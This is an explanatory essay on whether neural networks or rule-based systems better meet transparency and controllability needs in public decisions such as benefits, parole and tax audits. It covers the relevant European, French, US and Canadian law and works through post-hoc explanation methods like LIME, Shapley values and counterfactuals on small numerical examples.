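# Can neural networks be made transparent and controllable, and are rule-based systems any better?

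## What is being compared, and what do "transparent" and "controllable" mean?

Public authorities use computer programs to decide, or help officials decide, who receives a benefit, who gets parole and whose tax return is audited. Some of these programs apply rules that people wrote. Others are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusted using examples. People disagree about whether neural networks should be used for such decisions, and the disagreement is about transparency and controllability. Transparency is how far people can find out how a system decides in general and why it decided a particular case as it did. Controllability is how far people can specify, predict, correct and limit what it does.

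### The claim and the counter-view

Critics of neural networks argue that because nobody writes reasons into a network, nobody can say with confidence why it refused one claimant or guarantee how it will treat the next. They say a decision about a person's income or liberty requires both an explanation and such a guarantee, and that in many settings the law also requires reasons. They conclude that authorities should not use networks for such decisions until researchers can provide both.

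Some people who build networks accept much of this diagnosis. In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrowed a colleague's phrase to describe generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built". He added that developers cannot fully set the limits on such systems' behaviour. The essay is about very large networks that produce text. A small network that scores tax returns is far simpler, though its weights also come from training.

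The opposing view is that rules get much of their good reputation from small examples. A rule base, the full set of rules a system applies, can grow until nobody can follow it or safely change it, and a rule-based system as capable as a modern network might be just as hard to understand.

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an essay by the AI researcher John Wentworth, also argues that a hand-built model looks clear because its parts have names. One such model is a diagram in which the season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, and either of those can make the sidewalk wet. If random strings replaced the names, the program would run exactly as before, but a reader would learn almost nothing from the diagram. Wentworth takes interpretation to mean working out what an unnamed part corresponds to in the world, and he thinks that task is the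 same for a hand-built model as for a network. One reader of the essay found its title too strong and proposed a milder one: "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

### How a rule-based system decides

A rule-based system contains a store of facts about the case, a rule base, and an inference engine, which is the program that applies the rules to the facts. Each rule has the form IF condition THEN conclusion. The engine finds the rules whose conditions the facts satisfy, picks one, and adds its conclusion to the store. The new fact may satisfy the condition of another rule, so the engine repeats these steps until no rule can add a new fact. Programmers call this forward chaining. An engine can also work backwards from a question ("is this household entitled?") to the facts that would answer it.

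When several rules match at once, the engine needs a policy for choosing among them, such as taking the rule with the highest priority. That policy is separate from the individual rules and can change the outcome, so a person who has read every rule may still not know what the system will do.

The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) classifies rule-based systems as symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols "according to explicitly defined rules". Neural networks belong to subsymbolic AI, which uses an "implicit encoding of information" derived from experience or raw data.

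### How a neural network decides

A neural network takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. Each unit in it multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a number called the bias, and passes the total, z, through a function called the nonlinearity. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* starts with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. Another common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive totals and changes negative ones to zero.

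The nonlinearity lets the units between input and output, called hidden units, respond to combinations of inputs that no single weighted sum can capture. Without it, extra layers of units would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

For a very small problem a person can pick the weights by hand, as *Breaking Through*, a course chapter on networks with several layers, does. Normally training sets them. The procedure starts from random weights, feeds in an example with a known answer and measures the error. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. This rate is the gradient, and the procedure moves every weight a small step against it:

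new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Repeating this over many examples is gradient descent. No one decides what a given weight should mean. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar points out that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications and that no human can follow the exact route from input to prediction.

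### Simple learned models

A system is rule-based if people wrote its rules, and readable if a person can follow it. Many systems have only one of these qualities, though people often use "rule-based" as if it meant "readable".

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. An algorithm called CORELS searched data for if-then patterns and returned a list of three rules. Applied in order, the rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Rudin remarks that the list looks like a rule of thumb that somebody might have devised without data, but the algorithm found the ages and counts by searching the data.

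Such a list is a simple learned model, one fitted to data but kept small or constrained enough for a person to follow. Short decision trees and points scores with a few inputs are also simple learned models. How small the model must be depends on the field, and Rudin doubts that any all-purpose definition can exist. For tabular data, though, she considers the number of elements a useful guide, since people can handle only about seven (give or take two) at once.

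### One benefit decision, worked both ways

Suppose a benefit office looks at only two facts, a household's monthly income and the number of people in it. All the figures here are illustrative. The office could write two rules:

- Rule 1: IF a household has n people, THEN its income limit is €800 plus €300 for each person after the first.
- Rule 2: IF the household's income is below its limit, THEN grant the benefit.

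If no rule grants the benefit, the office refuses it. Suppose an applicant lives with two children on €1,300 a month. Only Rule 1 can apply at first, because the store holds no limit. The engine calculates €800 + 2 × €300 and adds the fact "limit: €1,400". Rule 2 can now apply because €1,300 is less than €1,400, and the office grants the benefit.

A network for the same job could have two inputs, x for income in thousands of euros and n for the number of people, and two hidden units, A and B, with ReLU as the nonlinearity:

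- A = max(0, −1.2x + 0.5n + 0.4)
- B = max(0, 0.9x − 0.1n − 0.7)
- score = 1.5A − 1.1B − 0.1

The office grants the benefit if the score is above zero. For the same applicant x is 1.3 and n is 3, so:

- A = −1.56 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 0.34
- B = 1.17 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.17
- score = 0.51 − 0.187 − 0.1 = 0.223

The result is again a grant. This network has only nine numbers, so a patient reader can set the score to zero and solve for the income at which the decision changes, which isn't feasible with a large network.

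| People in household | Income limit under the rules | Income limit implied by the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €800 | €694 |
| 2 | €1,100 | €1,072 |
| 3 | €1,400 | €1,380 |
| 4 | €1,700 | €1,688 |
| 5 | €2,000 | €1,996 |

The two systems nearly agree for most households, but a person living alone on €750 receives the benefit under the rules and is refused by the network. A reader who only glances at the nine numbers or checks only families will miss this. Even a reader who finds the gap can't tell from the weights whether it is an accident of training or reflects how caseworkers treated single people in the past decisions used as examples.

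Someone who wants to understand the decision can learn more from the rules than from the network. The rules show the applicant the limit, the €100 margin, and that another €100 a month would end the entitlement. They don't explain why each extra person adds €300, or whether "income" includes child maintenance. Wentworth's point about names also applies here. If a programmer renamed "limit" to "G17", the engine would grant the same benefits. Similarly, labelling unit A "need" and unit B "means" would make the network look clearer, but nobody would learn anything unless the labels happened to be right.

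### What "transparent" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) argued that people mean several different things when they call a model interpretable, and rarely say which. Researchers still rely on that analysis. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, sorts its models by the levels Lipton set out and still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. For a public decision, three questions matter most.

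One meaning of "transparent" is that a person can follow the whole system, which Lipton calls simulatability. Given the inputs and the model's parameters, a person should be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. People can disagree about what is reasonable, but only within the limits of human capacity. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently simulatable, and that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that even if each rule is simple, a person can't work out a decision in their head when there are very many rules.

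**Can a person understand the parts?** Lipton calls this decomposability. Each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". But looking at one part in isolation can mislead. The chapter *Scope of Interpretability* in an earlier edition of Molnar's book describes a house-price model that gives the number of rooms a negative weight. The weight makes sense only because the model also includes floor area, and buyers in that market prefer fewer, larger rooms when the total area is the same.

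**Can a person explain one decision?** A claimant usually wants this kind of explanation. Lipton treats it separately, as post hoc interpretation, which can be useful without revealing how the model works. In a rule-based system, the explanation can simply be the list of rules that applied. A neural network produces no such list, so someone has to run a separate method after the decision to get an explanation. That explanation is faithful only if it matches the computation that produced the decision.

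Lipton's third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on new data. Lipton notes that deep networks have no such guarantee. The guarantee matters to an authority that retrains its system every year, but it doesn't tell a claimant anything about last month's refusal.

Researchers do not agree on how these levels relate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats them as nested, so that a model a person can follow as a whole must also have understandable parts. The nine-number network may be a counterexample, because anyone can work through all of it with a pencil, yet A and B have no obvious meaning. But it is consistent with the survey's view if following a model requires reasoning about it as a whole, which takes more than arithmetic.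 By that stricter definition, the network cannot be followed as a whole, and its parts are not understandable either.

### What "controllable" can mean

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property that allows a controller, human or otherwise, to intervene in how an AI system functions. The system must be able to present its state to the controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. This definition covers intervention, but a public authority also has to decide beforehand what the system should do, so the term needs to cover four abilities.

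*Specifying* means stating what the system should do and having it do that. The office can write its policy down as rules, or it can choose examples and a measure of error and train a network on them, in which case the policy is whatever results from the training.

*Predicting* means knowing, before the system runs, what it will decide for a given kind of case. An official who wants to tell single people on €750 what to expect can find the answer by reading the two rules, but to get it from the network, the official has to run it or do the algebra.

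*Correcting* means changing a wrong pattern of decisions without affecting the right ones. Suppose a supervisor decides that the family of three on €1,300 should not have received the benefit. The supervisor could lower the amount for each extra person from €300 to €240. That reduces the family's limit to €1,280 and a five-person household's to €1,760, and leaves the limit for single people unchanged. The supervisor can calculate these effects before making the change.

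To correct the network, the supervisor could train it on this case with the answer "refuse", using a single step of gradient descent. With a sigmoid on the score, the usual logarithmic measure of error and a step size of 0.01, this changes all nine numbers. The implied limit for three people falls from €1,380 to €1,297, which produces the refusal. But the limits for five people and for a single person also fall, from €1,996 to €1,867 and from €694 to €658 respectively. Both the rule change and the network update therefore affect cases other than this family's. With two rules, the supervisor can see how far the effects extend, but in a rule base of thousands, other rules might depend on the same limit.

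*Limiting* a system means keeping it within bounds whatever the input. An office can do this from outside the system, for instance by ordering that no refusal to a household on less than €500 takes effect until an official has signed it. Such a limit works for both rule-based systems and neural networks, and nobody needs to understand the system to impose it.

### Why a system can have one property and lack another

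A decision tree can be too large to understand as a whole even when each of its decisions is easy to explain. A tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions in a row can end in more than a million different places, so nobody will ever take in all of it, but any single decision is a path of twenty answers that fits on one page. Molnar gives another example, a program that classifies an image by finding the most similar images on file and returning their most common label. Showing those images fully explains the prediction but gives no overview of how the program will treat images in general.

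Control does not require transparency, as the outside limit on refusals illustrates. ISO/IEC says controllability can be important when the underlying technique cannot offer full explainability. Transparency does not guarantee control either. The essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* invokes computational irreducibility, the idea that some systems' behaviour cannot be worked out by a shortcut, so even someone who knows everything about such a system may have to run it to find out what it will do.

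A system can also be transparent and controllable for some people and not for others. Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that are proprietary. If a company sells an authority a short set of rules and keeps them secret, the company's engineers can read and change them, but the claimant, and perhaps the authority too, can do neither. Publishing the rules would let the claimant read them, whereas publishing the weights of a large network would give the claimant billions of numbers and no explanation.

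## What must a high-stakes public decision be able to show?

In the benefit office's example, a person living alone on €750 a month would receive the benefit under the two rules, but the network refuses it. That person will want to know what they can demand from the office. No single statute or judgment gives a full answer, but the law in force in Europe and North America supports five tests:

1. The person gets reasons that they can understand and that match how the system reached the decision.
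2. The person can contest the decision before somebody who is free to change it.
3. The authority treats like cases alike and does not let forbidden grounds, such as ethnic origin, make the difference.
4. The authority can find and correct errors, both in the facts about one person and in the way the system treats a whole group.
5. An identifiable official controls the system and can answer for it.

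Several laws give people an explicit right to reasons and to challenge a decision. But treating like cases alike and correcting errors mostly appear as general duties on the authority, which a claimant will find harder to enforce.

### Reasons the person can understand

The main European law here is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A public authority will normally need a law that authorises the decision. Where such a decision is lawful, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Both articles cover automated processing of any kind, so they apply to a system of two rules as much as to a large neural network. Parole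 decisions mostly fall outside the GDPR, because a separate EU directive governs the use of personal data in carrying out criminal penalties.

For years lawyers disagreed about whether "meaningful information" meant an explanation of the individual decision. The leading authority is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The assessment company told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

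The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court added that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the customer's data had been different.

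By this standard, the benefit office could not answer the claimant by giving its network's nine numbers. Giving its rules would not always be enough either. Two rules are concise, but a printout of several hundred rules that an engine applied in turn is the kind of step-by-step description that the Court found inadequate.

The Court's suggestion about changed data would work for both kinds of system. The office could tell the person on €750 that the network would have granted the benefit if their income had been about €56 lower. It could find that figure by running the network repeatedly, even if nobody understood how the network works. The statement would be true and useful, but it would not explain why the limit for a single person is €694. National courts will have to decide whether such a statement describes the "principles actually applied".

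The word "actually" rules out a plausible explanation that is unconnected to the calculation. The customer in Vienna could not have checked for herself whether an explanation matched the calculation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must therefore give it to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that Austria could not keep a rule that trade secrets normally defeat such a request.

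French law requires more detail. Since 2018, a French authority may let an algorithm alone decide an individual case, but it must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes against the constitution, upheld the statute in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018). This detail can conflict with the concision the GDPR requires, so an authority subject to both may need to provide a short explanation and a longer one.

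Lanna (2026), in *France*, lists four disclosure duties that French authorities also have. They must provide general information about their algorithms, tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision and for what purpose, give details on request, and disclose the source code. These duties cover both the whole system and individual decisions. The source code of a rule-based tax program contains its rules, whereas a neural network's code mainly specifies how to multiply and add. Publishing that code without the weights would reveal almost nothing about how the network reaches a decision.

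### A real chance to contest

The CJEU reasons that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people, at minimum, the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the outcome. As worded, the article guarantees these rights only for decisions that depend on a contract or consent, which would exclude most decisions by public authorities. But in SCHUFA, the CJEU (2023) held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same three rights.

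A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what it held on her. The agency disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The Court of Justice concluded that if a third party "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the agency would have had no duty to disclose the information behind the score, and the lender could not have disclosed it because it did not have it.

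If an authority has a caseworker sign each decision, but the caseworker nearly always follows the score, the decision may still fall under Article 22. However, the judgment concerned two separate organisations, and applying it to a score that an authority calculates for its own staff would extend it. The Court also gave no figure for how often someone must depart from a score before they stop drawing strongly on it.

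In France, an authority that hears an appeal against an automated decision may not rely on the algorithm alone to decide the appeal. If the case reaches a court, the judge can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. The Conseil constitutionnel held that an authority may not let an algorithm decide alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret.

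An official hearing an appeal can compare each rule in a small rule base with the statute. With a large network, the official may have to decide the case afresh from the file. The claimant still gets a proper appeal, but the authority learns little about why the original decision was wrong.

The leading American case requires much less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a six-year prison sentence. The sentencing judge had referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The tool's maker treated how it weighted the factors as a trade secret, so Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy. The court disagreed, partly because he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score.

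The court required reports that contain a COMPAS score to carry written warnings, including one that the maker does not disclose how it calculates scores. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis therefore received a warning about the score's limits, but no explanation of the system or of his own score. The judgment does not directly contradict the French rule on secrets, because that rule covers decisions made by an algorithm alone and the Wisconsin judge had other grounds. American courts have been less tolerant of unexplained formulas that cut people's benefits, as in cases from Idaho and Arkansas.

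### Like treatment and correction of errors

A trained network, like a rule base, will normally give the same answer to the same inputs as long as it isn't changed. Networks that generate text are often an exception, because they choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. But the authority also has to justify treating people differently when their circumstances differ. The benefit office's network is much stricter than the rules only towards people living alone. Somebody has to decide whether those people should fare worse, and the network's weights contain no reasons for or against it.

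European law addresses this mainly through rules against discrimination. According to the CJEU, a law that authorises automated decisions must require the authority to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise the risk of errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discriminatory effects. France goes further and forbids authorities from letting an algorithm decide alone when it processes sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, religion or health.

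Leaving out a sensitive fact does not guarantee equal treatment. A network can pick up much the same pattern from an address or a work history, and a hand-written rule about addresses can have the same effect without its author intending it. An authority that holds no data on ethnic origin will also struggle to detect the problem. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore lets those who make or use AI systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias, as an exception and only where strictly necessary. Its examples include tools that score applications for public permits.

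Some errors are wrong facts in one person's file. The GDPR lets people see their data and have mistakes corrected, and the type of system makes little difference to this. Other errors affect a whole group, and one successful appeal will not fix them. The authority has to find the cause, change the system and identify the other people affected. The type of system matters more here. In the benefit example, the supervisor could see at once which people a change to Rule 1 would affect, but not which people a training step on the network would affect.

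### An official who answers for the system

The senators who referred the French statute to the Conseil constitutionnel argued, among other things, that an authority using an algorithm that learns would not know the rules behind its decisions and would have handed its rule-making power to a machine. The Conseil answered that the statute permits an authority to apply only rules and criteria it has defined in advance. The authority must also master the processing and any changes to it, so it may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

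The decision does not ban neural networks. Most networks learn during training and then stay fixed, as the benefit office's nine numbers do while it handles claims. An office that retrains its network every year and validates each version before using it would satisfy the decision's requirement on self-revision. It is less clear whether the office has "defined" its criteria if a training procedure chose them. The Conseil also did not specify whether validating a system means testing its results or understanding how it works. For a large network, the duty to explain each case in detail is probably the greater obstacle.

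Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more specific about who is responsible. The Treasury Board, which sets rules for the federal administration, issued it in 2019 and has revised it since. It binds federal departments but is not a statute. A senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, must assess a system's likely impact before the department uses it, and must publish the result. The official must also make sure the department tests for bias and gives people a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached a decision. Departments place each system on one of four impact levels, and a human must make the final decision at the upper two. The directive's definition of an automated decision system includes both rule-based systems and neural networks.

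### What the AI Act adds, and from when

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by purpose, including those that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits.

Articles 13 and 14 concern the system as a whole. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires makers to design a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The user here is the benefit office, not the claimant. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it runs. These people must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it.

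The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives the claimant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an official based the decision on the system's output, so in that respect it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. But it may require less information about the system itself. An office might comply by saying that the system flagged the file as doubtful and that the caseworker relied on the flag and on two missing payslips. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

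Legislators have postponed some of these duties, partly because the technical standards that makers need were late. The high-risk obligations were originally due on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending regulation of July 2026 changed the dates:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
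| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

A benefit office that starts using a system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design therefore has until August 2030 to comply. The amendment did not change Article 86, so it follows the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, which still stands according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing. It is uncertain how far claimants can already rely on Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems and the European Parliament and Council also postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An authority could argue that no system counts as high-risk for this purpose until then.

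### Where the law separates rules from learned models

| Source | Account that it requires | Rules and learned models |
|---|---|---|
| French law | The whole system and the single decision | Same duties, but no sole reliance on a system that revises its own rules unchecked |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The single decision | No difference |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The whole system, for the authority | Covers expert systems, but probably not programs that merely execute human-written rules |
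| AI Act, Article 86 | The single decision | As for Articles 13 and 14 |
| *State v. Loomis* | Neither, but a warning about the score's limits | No difference |
| Canada's directive | The whole system and the single decision | No difference |

The AI Act covers some rule-based systems but not others. Its recitals exclude systems that carry out operations only under rules that people defined, yet the 2026 amendment lists expert and knowledge-based systems as a category of AI technology. (An expert system is a rule-based system meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement.) The benefit office's two rules might count as AI if an inference engine chains them together, but not if a programmer writes them as two lines of ordinary code, although the claimant would get the same decision. The Act's data requirements are also lighter for systems that involve no training, covering only the data used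 to test them.

These laws require an authority to be able to do certain things, such as explain a decision and reconsider it, but let it choose the technology. None of them requires a model that people can read. To use these laws as an argument against neural networks, critics also have to show that authorities cannot do these things with one.

### Should machines meet a higher standard than officials?

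A caseworker who refuses a claim also has to give reasons, and those reasons may not be the real ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked the shoppers about their choice, none mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have influenced them. Choosing stockings is very different from deciding parole, but the result shows that people can sincerely give a reason that did not produce their decision.

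Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, citing evidence that human decision-making is also opaque. People justify an action by saying what they believed and wanted to achieve, and nobody asks a judge for a map of brain activity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour through beliefs and goals the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should work at the same level, and that regulators who demand an account of a system's internal structure may be asking for more than is necessary or helpful.

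Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, describing two kinds of situation in which an algorithm should be more transparent than a person. They apply the argument to automated transport, among other settings. Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance and the design stance helps to show why this might be reasonable. From the design stance, one explains a thing by how its parts are meant to work. If a self-driving car fails to stop at a junction, "it believed the road was clear" may be a fair description, but an engineer who has to prevent the next crash needs to know which component failed.

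Public decisions raise a similar need because of scale. A caseworker with an odd view of single people affects one caseload, and a colleague who hears the appeal may well disagree. If an authority used the benefit office's network nationwide, the network would refuse everyone living alone on between €694 and €800, and running it again on appeal would produce the same refusal. An official's reasons also constrain later decisions, because a claimant can quote them in the next case and ask for the same treatment, whereas an after-the-fact explanation of a network's decision does not constrain what the network decides next.

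A program is much easier to test than an official. An authority can run the same file through it a thousand times, changing only the claimant's age, which would be impractical with a caseworker. If such tests reveal bias more reliably than a caseworker's written reasons do, requiring the system to be readable as well may add little. Testing helps authorities find errors and check that they treat similar cases alike, but it does less for a claimant who wants to know whether the criteria were lawful.

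The law does not simply take officials at their word either. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested that the government's stated reason was contrived. So the stated reasons must be the actual ones, whether an official or a system makes the decision. A court can check an official's reasons by examining emails and questioning witnesses, but for a large network it needs a technical method of connecting the explanation with the calculation.

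The argument from scale does not favor rule-based systems over neural networks. A mistaken rule in a national benefit program also affects every household it covers and gives the same answer on appeal. If scale justifies a higher standard than officials face, hand-written rules must meet it too.

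## Do explanations made after a network has decided show why it decided?

An authority that uses a neural network has to obtain reasons for a decision after the network has made it. The main methods fit a simple model to the network's outputs for similar cases, divide the score among the inputs, measure how sensitive the score is to each input, or search for a change in the inputs that would reverse the decision.

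The benefit office's network is small enough that we can check these methods on it by hand. Suppose an applicant lives alone on €780 a month. The office's rules would grant the benefit, because the limit for one person is €800. But the network gives a score of −0.1 and refuses the benefit.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method called LIME on this idea. To explain how a program classified a document, LIME goes through these steps:

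1. Describe the document by the words it contains.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of words deleted.
3. Run the program on every copy and record the score.
4. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few words to the recorded scores. The weights of those words are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

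L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the program, z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of words present in that copy, and π(z) is the copy's weight. L measures how badly g imitates f near the original document. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation short.

LIME can expose serious faults that an accuracy figure alone doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of messages held back for testing. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

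For the benefit network, a simplified version of LIME can vary the applicant's income and fit a straight line to the scores. At incomes of €580, €680, €780, €880 and €980, the network's scores are 0.206, 0.026, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.190. If all five count equally, the line falls by about 0.09 for every extra €100 and crosses zero at about €746. But the network grants the benefit only below €694, so an applicant with an income of €720 who relied on the line would wrongly expect to qualify.

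Choosing nearer incomes doesn't help, because the network's score is −0.1 everywhere between €760 and €800, so the line is flat and income seems to have no effect. Somebody has to decide how wide "near" is, and that choice changes the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and telling the user. Another problem is the random sampling, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in LIME's results.

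### Dividing the score among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among cooperating players. When they are used to explain a network's decision, the inputs are the players and the score is the winnings. The method calculates how much each input contributed to the difference between a person's score and a reference score.

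Suppose a tax office's network scores returns from 0 to 100, and the office audits any return that scores 50 or more. One return has three unusual features: the taxpayer filed late (L), runs a cash business (C) and claimed a large deduction (D). The office runs the network on every combination of these features, replacing any feature left out with an ordinary value.

| Unusual features kept | Score |
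|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| L | 22 |
| C | 28 |
| D | 13 |
| L and C | 46 |
| L and D | 31 |
| C and D | 49 |
| L, C and D | 70 |

Late filing adds 12 points to an ordinary return, 18 points if the taxpayer also has a cash business, 18 if there is also a large deduction, and 21 if there are both. Its effect depends on what is already there, so the method averages over every order in which the features could be added. The general formula for input i is

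φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the size of that set and v is the score. With three inputs the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Late filing therefore gets 12/3 + 18/6 + 18/6 + 21/3 = 17 points. The same calculation gives 29 points for the cash business and 14 for the deduction. Together they make 60, exactly the difference between 70 and 10.

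That exact total is the method's great attraction, but the contributions don't show how the score would change if one input changed. The 17 points are an average over mostly hypothetical returns. If this taxpayer had filed on time, the score would have fallen by 21 points to 49, and the office would not have audited the return. The number of combinations doubles with each added input and exceeds a billion for 30 inputs, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

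### Measuring sensitivity with a saliency map

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network's score for a label, such as "husky", is most sensitive to. A basic map uses the same calculus as training to find how the score changes with each pixel, then displays the most influential pixels brightly.

Rudin points out that a saliency map may show which part of an image a network uses without showing how the network uses it. In her example, a photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it a convincing explanation.

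The same calculation works for a table of numbers, so it can be applied to the benefit network. For a one-person household, the network's score is the same at every income from €750 to €889. A tiny change in income or household size would not affect the score of the applicant on €780, so both inputs get a sensitivity of zero and a map for this refusal would be blank.

### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

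A counterfactual explanation has the form "you would have been approved if...". The method searches for the smallest change to the inputs that gives a different decision. Anyone with access to the network can check the explanation by running the network on the changed inputs.

The applicant on €780 would have received the benefit if their income had been about €86 lower or if the household had included a second person. The applicant can't sensibly act on either fact, so the search needs limits on which inputs may change and a measure of how big a change is. Choosing that measure requires judgement, because mathematics alone can't determine how €86 a month compares with an extra household member.

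The office can also choose which reason to give the taxpayer, because any one of three changes would have prevented the audit. The score would have been 49 without the late filing, 46 without the deduction and 31 without the cash business. If the office mentions only the late filing, the taxpayer may never learn that the network gives higher scores to cash businesses.

Counterfactuals also go out of date. When the supervisor in the earlier example trained the benefit network on a single corrected case, the limit for one person fell from €694 to €658. Someone who had received a letter giving the limit as €694 and reapplied with an income of €680 would be refused again.

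### One refusal, several explanations

| Method | Question | Answer for the applicant on €780 |
|---|---|---|
| Local line, €580 to €980 | What simple pattern fits the scores nearby? | Each extra €100 costs 0.09 points |
| Local line, €760 to €800 | The same, closer to the case | Income has no effect |
| Shapley values, compared with a family of three on €1,300 | What accounts for the difference from the reference? | Income +0.77, household size −1.09 |
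| Shapley values, compared with a single person on €600 | The same, with another reference | Income −0.27, household size 0 |
| Saliency | What would a tiny change do? | Nothing |
| Counterfactual | What would reverse the decision? | An income about €86 lower |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. Income counts for the applicant in one row and against them in the next because the reference household changed. An authority could pick whichever row suited it, and the applicant would have no way to know that the others existed.

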